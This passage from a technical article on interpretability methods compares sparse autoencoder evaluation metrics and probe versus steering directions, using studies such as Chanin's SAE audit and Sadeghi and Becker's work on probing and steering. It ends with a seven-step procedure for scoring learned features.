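| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The first three measures could not detect the shuffling because they depend only on when latents activate. SCR and TPP did detect it, so they can detect a ruined SAE even though they rank working ones badly. A probe accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks because random latents come close to it (last row), as with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines.

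### A precise measure can be invalid

Squared error and explained variance separated the SAEs most cleanly, each with a ratio of 14.2. Squared error was also the most consistent measure when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, which differed only in how many nested groups the program sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each version from three random seeds, and squared error ranked the four in the same order every time. For nine of the 34 scores in this comparison, a different version came out best with each seed, which is about what random choice could produce.

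This consistency makes squared error a precise measure, but not necessarily a valid one. The version with one sampled group had the best squared error for all three seeds, while the version with two groups scored best on sae-probes with five latents for all three, so the two measures can't both identify the version with the best features.

On *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, squared error is the most precise measure, but it favours the wrong SAEs in some comparisons. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstructions but poor features. The handmade SAE with the correct 50 features also had a higher error than the trained SAE with mixed ones. Squared error is still good for detecting that a change in training had an effect, but a noisier measure with a known relation to feature recovery is more useful for judging whether the features improved.

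Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable measure of feature quality in the audit, though no measure passed every test. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the four similar ones, which are more like the SAEs researchers usually compare.

### Reading a feature and changing it

All of these label-based scores measure whether information is present, but a network may compute a property in one layer and never use it again. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. *Steering* does this by adding a direction to the activation.

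The best direction for reading a property from an activation may be the wrong one to add when steering. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, T + P and P, where T is truth and P is popularity, and later layers recover truth by subtracting the second from the first. The best probe does the same, so its direction is (1, −1) and its R² is 1, while the first coordinate alone has an R² of only 0.5. But adding (1, 0) raises truth without changing popularity, whereas adding (1, −1) also lowers popularity. The probe's correction for popularity makes it read truth more accurately, but causes this unwanted change when its direction is used for steering.

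Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes, given by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for two groups, such as true and false answers, and Σ is the covariance of activations within each group. When λ is very large, w points along the difference between the averages. Smaller values of λ correct for directions in which activations vary a lot within the groups. Pushing activations harder along a direction has larger effects overall, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at push strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

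In three language models, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in averages than the best directions for reading were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best reading directions ranked examples correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in averages. How well they steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, they had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the difference in averages, but for sentiment they steered about as well.

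The difference in averages isn't always the better choice for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), such a direction separated examples best on a set of conflicting instructions, but it scored only 0.156 on steering and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probe directions scored 0.530. A researcher can't tell which direction will work without testing them.

### Maximum R² can select an unused direction

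Training a probe for R² can make the gap between reading and use much wider. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes by ordinary least squares, which maximises R² on the training data, and by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. On each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

c / (s + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the label, s is its variance and n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a component with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight falls to about 0.01 and the second only to 0.45. A tiny accidental covariance can therefore dominate an unpenalised probe.

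Researchers predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from Llama-2-7B's activations. Then, for pairs of people, they swapped the activations' components along each direction. If the model uses a direction, the swap should move its guess of a person's birth decade towards the other person's. They used this test to choose the ridge penalty and also to train a direction.

| Direction | R² for birth year | Squared error after the swap |
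|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.93 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.31 | 6.4 |

Swapping along the direction with the highest R² had no useful effect, since the error of 13.7 is the same as without a swap. Activations vary very little along this direction, so the swap changes them only slightly, but the probe's large weights imply that even a small change should be enough to change the birth year.

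Held-out data revealed the problem in this case, because the least-squares probe's R² fell to about 0.62 on new people, below the ridge probe's 0.72. Held-out data did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output because the network did not use the covariance, even though it was stable in the activations.

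Other studies also found a difference between what a probe can read and what a network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that a probe shares with the model changed outputs far more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in the image models it tested, probes could read the number of objects from parts of the final layer that no longer affected the answer. A low probe score doesn't show that a network ignores something, either. In the middle layers of those models, probes could read little about the number from parts that changed the answer when replaced.

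Interventions need their own checks. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that learned features typically responded to only one concept, but steering with a single feature often affected many concepts. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning that an unnatural edit can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, so they swapped in values from real inputs.

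### A scoring procedure

Each step below guards against a failure that the other steps can miss.

1. Choose the feature on one set of data and score it on another, holding out whole topics. This catches memorised labels, lucky choices among thousands of latents, and features that only identify the topic. Keep the readout fixed, because refitting it would hide a feature whose relation to the label reverses.

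2. For every known proxy, build a test set on which it is uncorrelated with the label, and report the proxy's own score beside the feature's. This catches the feature that gets 0.81 by tracking popularity. It can't catch a proxy that nobody has thought of.

3. Estimate the labels' reliability, even if they seem correct, by having someone check a sample independently. A score above the reliability is a sign that the feature is predicting label error.

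4. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, and again with random latents. The first shows how well the best of many useless latents would do, and the second shows how much a probe can achieve without any learned features. A probe may also memorise individual words. For that case, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), in which every word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. They subtract the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. When the aim is a list of latents, Enkhbayar's knockoffs can limit the share of false discoveries.

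5. Test the measure on an oracle and on deliberately damaged features. If a perfect SAE loses to trained ones, as it did on SCR, the measure is unsuitable for choosing between them. If shuffling the output directions doesn't lower the score, the score can't support any claim about those directions.

6. Repeat both the training and the scoring with several random seeds. This catches a winner that depends on luck. Repeated scoring alone isn't enough, since it misses differences between training runs. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations of the scoring noise, and averaging three scores for each reduces this to about 2.3.

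7. To show that the network uses the feature, change it and compare the effect with that of a random direction that disturbs unrelated text equally. When Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "unknown", it declined to answer 44 percentage points more of the questions it had been getting wrong with low consistency. A random direction added only 7 points, so most of the effect came from the chosen direction. Among questions the model had answered wrongly but sometimes got right, steering corrected 11% and a random direction corrected 6%. With only 71 such questions, that difference is too small to show that steering helped the model retrieve the right answer.
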